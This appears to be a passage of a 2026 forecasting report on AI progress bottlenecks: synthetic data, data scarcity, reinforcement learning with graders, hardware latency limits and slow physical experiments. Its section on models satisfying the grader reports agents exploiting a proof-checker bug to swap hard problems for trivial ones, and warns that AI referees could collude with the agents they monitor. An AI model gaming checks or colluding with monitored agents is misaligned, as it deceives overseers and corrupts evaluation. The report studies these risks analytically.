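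Keeping the human data doesn't solve every problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data remain worse than models trained on real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But its comparison held the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaced a real one. It also covers synthetic data with a consistent bias, which, unlike random errors, doesn't average out as more data is added. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, and constructs artificial cases in which collapse is rapid when those assumptions fail.

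The experiment that discards human data is a poor guide to current practice, because developers keep their human data. The design that accumulates data is closer, but it adds raw model output, whereas developers filter and rewrite model output and often check it. Synthetic data is already a large part of some training mixtures. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that model output made up 4.5 trillion of 19.7 trillion training tokens, and that the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the listed training data by size. Most of the rest is rewrites, worked solutions and other reasoning data.

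These mixtures show that developers can train useful models on a lot of synthetic text, but not that a frontier lab can keep improving this way. A smaller developer can learn from a stronger model, but the leader has none to copy, so it needs some way to produce data better than its own model's usual output, such as letting the model think for longer or keeping only the answers that pass a reliable check. If this fails, the model will probably produce less varied output and get worse at predicting new human text, even as it predicts synthetic text well.

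### Would a data shortage stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of data would stop a software-only singularity, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
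- **Quality:** the data covers the right skill but doesn't show it done well enough, as when a model has only mediocre solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** the data doesn't show the skill at all. A developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

Forethought expects the quantity of data to cause little trouble, because better software reaches the same ability with less compute and data. Quality is a larger concern. Developers now improve their data by filtering text and paying experts, but neither method can supply examples better than the best human work. AI systems would have to construct those examples themselves, which would cost more.

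Training data would cover AI research less well as the field advanced. Today's models can work with current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that explain or use them. No such material would exist for a method that an AI system had just invented, so the system might use the method badly.

Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion and therefore wouldn't stop the acceleration. That conclusion follows if the proportion stays constant. In the invented example below, when data is plentiful, each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

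| Step | Plentiful data | Every step takes 50% longer | The delay grows 1.5-fold at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

Progress still accelerates if the delay stays constant, but not if it grows. The delay could grow if checking the work gets harder as AI systems move further beyond what people can do, and it could shrink if the systems come to need fewer examples to learn. Forethought notes that data in many areas has already approached the best human quality, apparently without slowing software progress, which suggests that the effect is small. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed also suggests this, but only for well-specified tasks. The argument remains largely untested for work that is hard to grade.

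Forethought also expects the explosion to produce a learning method that needs as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Forethought guesses that they could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year. It points out that good learning methods transfer widely. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go.

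But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in both cases, because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. Most jobs have no such simulator. Four months of recordings also can't capture outcomes that take longer to appear, however many people take part. They would show how an engineer designs a bridge, but not which design choices caused trouble five years later. Companies may refuse to share their records, though Forethought thinks high prices or exclusive agreements would persuade many of them.

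Forethought argues fairly convincingly that a lack of data wouldn't halt an explosion already under way in software research. The argument gives less reason to expect one soon, since Forethought accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

### Which kinds of data are scarce

*A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, observes that AI systems tend to lag in areas the web covers poorly, where data is private, expensive or nonexistent. The table compares six kinds of data.

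| Data | Existing stock | Cost of one more unit | Can computation produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | About 300 trillion effective tokens | Several dollars per 1,000 words from paid writers | Yes, but unchecked output can repeat errors and lose variety |
| Code | Large, though good code is scarce | Low when tests can check it | Yes, most easily for programs with clear requirements |
| Recorded expert work | Small, and mostly private | An expert's time, plus the employer's consent | Partly, where AI can already do the work and someone can check it |
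| Video | Equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens | Low for ordinary scenes | Yes, but generated scenes may break physical laws |
| Robot actions | Very small | Robot time, and often an operator's time | Partly, in simulations |
| Biological measurements | Huge for DNA sequences, small for the effects of treatments | Laboratory work and waiting | No; it can only predict results that someone must then measure |

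Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying ten million people to write all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is too expensive for general pretraining, but paying experts for a few million words on a rare skill is affordable.

A large stock of data doesn't help if it lacks the information a model needs. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as 30 tokens, so their estimate of the video stock equals about 1.4 million years of footage. Very little of it records the forces and motor commands that a robot needs to learn. If 10,000 people each operated a robot for 2,000 hours a year, for example, they would record about 2,300 years of robot actions annually.

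The same problem is clearer in biology. A 2015 forecast cited by Villalobos and colleagues put new genomic data at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, while all the text on the indexed web is about 2,000 terabytes. But a person's DNA sequence doesn't show whether a drug will help them, and more computation can't replace measuring the drug's effect.

Spending would show whether data has become the bottleneck. In 2024, the leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected a data bottleneck to reverse this. A forecaster can look for the same change in a single field, such as robotics, by checking whether companies spend more on operators to collect data than on chips.

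## Can success be graded cheaply? Mathematics, software and open-ended work

In 2026, AI improved fastest at work that a computer can check. Progress in mathematics and programming had shown no lasting slowdown by December. AI also improved quickly at freelance projects, which people have to judge, but from a much lower starting point. AI systems working alone still could not answer new research questions well. To forecast a capability, it therefore helps to know how long it takes to judge a result, how much that costs, and how often the judgment is wrong.

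### How a grader replaces human examples

A developer that lacks expert examples can sometimes use a grader instead. This method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has five steps:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer.
2. The model writes a group of answers, often 16.
3. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
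5. It then changes the model's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the fourth step computes the advantage

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. If four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. At once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.16%. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and they need harder ones as it improves.

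However, they don't need worked solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 computer-generated answers each, for a total of 1.6 million graded answers, or about 34 per problem.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that models can write as much text as anyone wants, but AI developers are short of independent evidence that a text is true. It suggests using commercial outcomes as graders, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs platforms for such transactions, but the idea could still extend cheap grading beyond mathematics and code.

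Even a cheap grader measures only part of what people want:

| Work | Possible grader | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Rewriting a program in another language | The old program's tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Exploiting a software flaw | Running the attack on a copy of the target | Defences that the copy lacks |
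| Finding software flaws | Confirming each reported flaw | Flaws that the model did not report |
| Freelance project | A person who compares it with a professional's work | Faults that appear only in use |
| Research paper | Expert reviewers | Whether the result will matter in ten years |

### How far more training helps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what extra training of this kind achieves. They describe a model's success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ as

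$$R = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best method, ScaleRL, had a $B$ of about 2 in one set of comparisons. At that value, a run reaches 80% of its possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times, so most of the improvement comes within a few doublings of compute.

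Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then trained the model for another 50,000. The later results closely followed the curve's prediction.

But the ceiling depended on the model and the training method. With one common method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. When a training run flattens, that combination of model, method and problems has reached its limit. The capability has saturated only if new combinations stop helping as well.

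Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over those extra steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics were also more reliable than those for coding and planning. The evidence supports extrapolating such a fit within the subject that the model trained on, and over about one doubling of compute, which takes less than eight months if compute triples every year.

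Reinforcement learning has also benefited from starting with little compute, which can't happen again. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining. From there, reinforcement-learning compute could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Now that the later training stages use at least as much compute as pretraining, they can't keep growing much faster than a developer's total compute. Skills that can be graded cheaply may therefore be more sensitive to a compute slowdown than their recent progress suggests, though no such effect had appeared by December 2026.

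### Does training create abilities or draw them out?

Researchers disagree about what this training does. It may teach a model new ways to reason, or it may only make the model use more often what it could already do occasionally. To find out, they give the model many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it is

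$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 1,024 attempts, a success rate of 1% becomes near certainty.

Cheng and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that reached opposite results. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts but worse when given many, which suggests that training had narrowed what they could do. Liu and colleagues trained for longer and found that the models could solve more problems than before.

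Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their own experiments. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the success rate on a single attempt rose while the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts fell. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate rose from 34% to 51%.

The first pattern can arise when training discourages a strategy that some problems need. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. If training instead encourages a rare strategy that works, both averages rise. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often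 a model uses its existing strategies is enough to produce either result.

They also compared the strategies in the models' answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may not have introduced those strategies, since one that the original model uses in 1% of its answers has an 85% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

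If training only draws out existing abilities, a capability will level off once the model reliably does what it used to do rarely. Further progress would then need a better pretrained model or more searching for each answer. The higher ceilings of larger models fit this view. But the limit could be far away. Raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten is as useful as a new ability, and AI systems have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about where the limit lies for frontier models.

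A forecast of uneven progress depends more on whether skills transfer between tasks. Training on mathematics improved mathematics in both model families that Cheng and colleagues tested, Qwen and Gemma, but on many other tasks it made one family better and the other worse. Progress in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a model will also improve at work that nobody can grade.

### Mathematics

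Open problems in mathematics were resolved much faster in 2026 than in any earlier year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked the problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

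Forecasters should be careful with this count because the list is finite. If AI keeps resolving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the number resolved per period will drop from 32 to 22 and then to 15, even if its ability doesn't change. The remaining problems are probably harder, too. A better measure would be the share of similarly difficult problems that AI resolves.

OpenAI's 6 October release shows why the grader matters. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, a success rate of 9%. Nearly two-thirds of the results solve the whole problem, and most of the others solve special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at \$100 to \$1,000 per result.

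Without an automatic checker, a mathematician would have to read thousands of failed proofs to find the good ones. Lean, a proof checker, can reject a flawed proof without anyone reading it, and 42% of the OpenAI results came with a complete Lean proof. The others depend on slower checks. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14.

Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check, because one case disproves a general claim, but they seem to account for only a minority of AI's successes. They made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

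Lean makes it easy to check whether a proof is correct, but deciding whether the theorem is important still takes judgement and time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports knowing of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

Progress was more limited on elliptic curves, even though the results are easy to check. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, and its rank measures how many independent rational solutions it has. Finding $n$ independent solutions proves that the rank is at least $n$, and a computer can verify this quickly. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series on mathematics and AI, presented the search for higher ranks as an example of AI's current limits. AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since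 August, but they used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

A likely reason is that a failed search gives little information about where to look next. Cheap grading therefore makes fast progress possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the model also needs some chance of success, or at least a sign that one failure was closer to success than another.

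### Software and hacking

Programmers already write tests that can grade much of their work. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI translating Bun, a JavaScript tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Despite its size, this task is unusually easy to grade because the new version can be checked against the old one. Designing a product that customers will like takes less code, but there is no earlier version to check it against.

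The same difference appears in hacking. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model had also become much better at finding flaws in practice.

Grading may explain part of this difference. A developer can automatically grade thousands of attempted attacks by checking whether each one gained control of the test machine. Reported flaws are harder to grade because some may be false alarms, and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program to show how many the model missed. But the lack of such a list also makes progress harder to measure. Epoch's result could mean that models had improved less at finding flaws, or only that the evidence could not show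 how much they had improved.

Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw would let an ordinary user gain greater control over the machine. Because the system could confirm its own findings, false alarms became easy to remove, but the number of missed flaws remained unknown.

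### The "growing chasm" and freelance work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that gap is growing, forecasts based on mathematics and code will increasingly overstate what AI can do elsewhere.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

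The table compares this rise, in odds, with the one on FrontierMath, the collection of hard mathematics problems.

| Test | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best model | 40% | 94% | 24× |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | 2.5% | 41.3% | 27× |
| Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 2.5% | 21% | 10× |

The gap between the best scores grew from about 38 to 53 percentage points. Measured as odds, both best scores rose by about the same factor, but this took about nine months in mathematics and a little over a year in freelance work, so mathematics still improved faster. The comparison is rough because doubling the odds may not represent the same improvement on both tests, and the freelance result depends heavily on one model.

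The index's rise is strong evidence that open-ended work as a whole has not stalled, and only weak evidence that the gap between capabilities is growing. However, freelance projects are among the easier open-ended tasks to grade, because the client has written down what they want and the judge can compare the result with a professional's work. A new research question has no such brief and no finished work to compare against.

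### Research without an answer key

The main evidence Kapoor and colleagues cite is a test of AI agents' research ability, run by their own evaluation project, CRUX. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were unpublished, so the answers could not be looked up. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results and clearly rejected both.

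Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to satisfy with a different approach to a question they have already answered. But the pattern agrees with Epoch's test, in which agents could run experiments but could not match a new training method. An agent can see at once that something is wrong when a program crashes, but it gets no such warning when an experiment runs perfectly and can't answer the question.

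Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that wrote five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a specialist workshop, but below the standard for a conference's main programme. They gave low marks for novelty and generality. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area also changed the kind of research the agent did.

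The gap seems real for research but much less clear for commissioned work. A forecaster needs repeated tests of the same kind to see whether it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. If authors start accepting some of the papers, research may follow the same path as freelance work, which also started near zero.

### When models learn to satisfy the grader

The Evaluation Problem, as Genewein and colleagues call it, could slow progress even in capabilities that now have good graders. As AI systems get better at raising a score, they can reach the top scores on benchmarks, and they can also exploit faults in the grader, which raises the score without improving the work.

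A small error rate in grading matters more as problems get harder. In the invented example below, a model attempts 4,000 problems, and the grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Share of problems solved | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 9% | 360 | 182 | 34% |
| 1% | 40 | 198 | 83% |

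The grader works well on the easy set and is almost useless on the hardest. If a developer trains a model with it, most of the rewards on the hardest problems go to mistakes, and the model learns to repeat them. Ding and Wang likewise argue that imperfect rewards limit how far a system can improve by learning from its own graded work.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents got around a proof checker. The agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference and had to prove harder and harder conjectures. When they began to struggle, one found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

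Lean-style checking is still useful despite the bug, because its designers can fix a bug once they know about it. Fixing a grader is much harder when people disagree about what good work is. It is also harder when the work is better than anything people can do, because comparing it with human solutions no longer helps.

### Can models do the grading?

Better models can also be better graders. They can read thousands of reports, invent new tests and look for cheating, and they get cheaper every year. Checking is often easier than doing, so a model might be able to identify a good experiment before it can design one. Genewein and colleagues think AI could help evaluation keep pace, and they see the whistleblowing agents as a sign that models can detect misconduct nobody had anticipated.

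But a model may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. Suppose two graders each accept 5% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.25% of wrong answers. If they make the same errors, the rate stays at 5%. Models trained on similar text with similar methods probably fall somewhere in between. Genewein and colleagues also warn that AI referees could collude with the agents they watch or be persuaded by them.

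Persuasive writing can mislead people grading research, because they often see only the finished paper, and the write-ups in Epoch's test described the work too favourably. The AI reviewers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* also read only the papers, and nobody had compared their standards with human reviewers' decisions, so their scores can't show how close the work came to being publishable.

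Genewein and colleagues discuss another option, grading AI by its progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Such progress is harder to fake, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback is slow and noisy, and models would learn little from it. Developers would have to choose between this and a faster grader that models can exploit.

A forecaster can check an AI grader by having experts judge a random sample of the same work without seeing its scores. If the grader's scores rise over several generations of models while the experts' ratings stay flat, the models are learning to score higher without doing better work. If both rise, a task that once needed expert judgement has become cheap to grade, and progress on it may speed up. A forecaster who has classed the task as permanently hard to grade may wrongly predict a stall.

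## How much must wait for the physical world?

Some work stays slow even when success is easy to grade, because the result takes months to arrive. In December 2026, delays inside the computer were not yet slowing AI seriously. The largest known training run would have had to be about 40 times larger before moving data between chips began to leave them idle much of the time. Delays outside the computer matter more, especially in medicine and hardware, where faster thinking stops helping once waiting takes up nearly all the remaining time.

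### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Training makes many small updates to the model's parameters, each based on the model's errors on one batch of text. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so it has to wait for that one to finish. Within an update, the data passes through the model's layers in order, because each layer works on the output of the one before. The corrections then pass back through the layers in reverse.

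Chips can share the work within each step, but they must then exchange partial results. As each chip's share shrinks, the chip spends more of its time on these exchanges. Chips also wait for data from their own memory. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that it therefore needs to multiply tables of at least about 900 by 900 numbers to stay busy.

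Loading the training data is a smaller problem, at least for text. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of hardware limits, estimates that training a language model requires reading less than one megabyte a second from storage. Training on images and video requires far more, so slow storage is more likely to delay it.

### The limits on a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s. At about $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP, the chips fell below 80% of the efficiency a single chip can sustain. Beyond that size, extra chips still speed up training, but each adds less than the one before.

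The "latency wall" is a harder limit. Even a tiny message takes time to arrive, and a chip needs a few microseconds to start and finish any multiplication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each multiplication and the exchange that follows. For a model with 100 blocks of layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest possible run follows in four steps:

1. Each block needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so an update takes at least $4\times100\times9$ microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
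2. Three months leave time for 2.2 billion updates, which cover 8.8 quadrillion tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model can have 440 trillion parameters.
4. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP.

Adding more chips cannot raise this figure. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the limit between $3\times10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP, assuming larger batches and training runs of up to nine months. It used one of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency measurements, so the two estimates are not independent.

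Doubling the batch size allows four times the compute, because the same number of updates covers twice as many tokens and the model can then be twice as large. Halving the latency has the same effect. The table shows how far Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect different changes to move the point where efficiency drops.

| Change | Run size at which efficiency drops |
|---|---|
| None (standard H100 cluster) | $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP |
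| Latency ten times lower | $1\times10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | $4\times10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Both | $5\times10^{31}$ FLOP |
| Much larger batches | $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP |

The last row is the least certain. A larger batch gives a more reliable correction, but with diminishing returns. In the standard approximation, an update with batch size $b$ achieves a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

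of the progress possible with unlimited text, where $b_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the corrections vary between examples. At $b=b_{\text{noise}}$ the fraction is a half, and doubling the batch raises it only to two-thirds. Better models can use larger batches, but nobody knows how much larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful size grows about 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The last row assumes 2.1-fold, based on research at DeepSeek, and they consider it rather optimistic.

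Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss, but a model trained without those layers from the start might do worse.

### How close present runs are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP in July 2025, training runs would reach the efficiency limit in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032.

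These dates are probably too early, because developers have found ways to improve models without such large runs. Kaplan's figure of less than $10^{26}$ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is at least 200 times below the efficiency limit. This figure includes the later training stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

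Text may run short before training reaches the latency wall. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP needs about 260 trillion tokens, nearly all of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. A run at the latency wall would need about 30 times that stock. Developers could train larger models on less text, which would also require fewer updates and so move the wall further away.

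Training time sets a closer limit. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold annual growth of training compute, that growth would slow to about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

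Reinforcement learning adds a delay that these calculations leave out, because the model has to finish an answer before anyone can grade it. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens would take 17 minutes, and a thousand updates that each wait for such an answer would take 12 days. Developers can train the model on finished answers while it is still writing others, but the model then learns from answers that a slightly older version of it wrote.

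### How fast a model can write

A language model usually writes one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips must read from memory all the parameters the model uses and pass the result through every layer. Arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model responds. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed.

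A rough calculation shows how these delays add up. Suppose a model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters for each token and runs on eight H100s. Together, the chips read 27 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 3.7 milliseconds. With 100 layers, four multiplications per layer and Epoch's estimate of 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, the other delays add 5.5 milliseconds. The model would then write about 110 tokens a second. Doubling the memory speed would raise this by only 25%, because the other delays would stay the same.

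At 110 tokens a second, a model writes about 90 words a second, much faster than anyone can type, so writing speed rarely holds back ordinary office work. It matters more for long chains of reasoning, since a chain of a million tokens takes two and a half hours at that rate. A thousand copies of the model could try a thousand different approaches in that time, but they could not finish a single chain a thousand times sooner if every step depended on the last.

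Real-time action allows even less time. A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction, long enough for this model to write two tokens. Developers can use a smaller model for quick reactions and a larger one for planning. They can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check all at once, which saves time when the drafts are mostly right.

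A forecaster can test whether speed is what limits a model by running it at different speeds on tasks with a deadline. If it succeeds no more often at higher speeds, something else is limiting it.

### What faster thinking does to a whole project

Many physical processes run at their own pace. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, while many human cells in a laboratory take about a day. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 rounds of division, so the bacteria need about seven hours and the human cells nearly three weeks. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in a leading chip factory, and building the factory or a large data centre takes years.

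Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such waits on a whole project. Suppose a project takes time $T$, and a share $w$ of it is waiting that nobody can shorten. If the rest goes $s$ times faster, the new time is

$$wT+\frac{(1-w)T}{s}$$

Dividing the old time by the new one gives

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{w+\frac{1-w}{s}}$$

If a ten-month project consists of six months of thinking and four months of waiting, AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about two days, but the project would still take just over four months. The overall speed-up would be 2.46 times, and infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 2.5.

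| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 40% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.25× |

Faster thinking also makes reducing the waiting time more valuable. In the ten-month project, waiting now accounts for more than 98% of the remaining time, so halving the waiting time would nearly double the overall speed-up, to 4.9.

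### Drug development

Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016) timed the stages of drug development in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. The table gives the average time from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Average length |
|---|---|
| From making the compound to the first human test | 31 months |
| Phase I trials, mainly for safety | 20 months |
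| Phase II trials, for early signs of benefit | 30 months |
| Phase III trials, large comparisons | 31 months |
| Regulator's review | 16 months |

The total is 128 months, or almost 11 years. If AI reduced the first stage to nothing, the total would fall to 97 months, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Cutting the review to one month as well would bring the speed-up to 1.6 times. Further gains would have to come from the trials, which take most of the time. The figures exclude the research that comes before anyone makes the compound, where AI could save more years.

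But only part of the 81 months of trials is biological waiting. Companies also spend time finding patients, signing up hospitals and deciding whether to continue. The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech went from its first human trial in April 2020 to emergency authorisation in Britain that December. The companies overlapped the trial stages and enrolled about 44,000 people in the main trial. A forecaster who had treated the average stage lengths as a physical minimum would have been wrong by years.

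### When the waiting can shrink

Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on one another. A laboratory that can test 1,000 compounds at once gets all the results in the time one test takes. Large trials also save time when researchers are waiting for rare events. The main vaccine trial needed enough infections to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group, and doubling the number of participants roughly halves the wait for those infections. But a larger trial can't show any sooner whether a drug is still safe after five years of use.

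Researchers sometimes measure an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This can save years if the sign predicts the outcome well, but otherwise a useless drug may look like a success.

Simulation works when scientists know the relevant rules and a computer can apply them accurately enough. Chip designers, for example, can find many faults by simulating a circuit instead of waiting three months for a wafer. No comparable simulation can show everything a new drug will do in a human body. A model trained on past measurements may help researchers choose what to test, but its predictions are least reliable for compounds unlike any in the data.

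Choosing experiments better can also reduce how many are needed. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AI could propose better hypotheses and search through them more efficiently. This helps most when many experiments fail. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach approval. If AI raised that to 24%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each one still took as long. Amdahl's law describes the time one project takes, so forecasting how many drugs will succeed also requires the failure rate and the number of trials that can run at once.

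### The Embodied Bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues describe a stronger version of the argument, which they call the Embodied Bottleneck. It starts from the abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. To get past this barrier, AI might have to form its own concepts from raw observations and test them against reality. It could propose a new physical law in seconds but would still have to wait for the experiment. If so, progress towards superintelligence might slow to the pace of experimental science.

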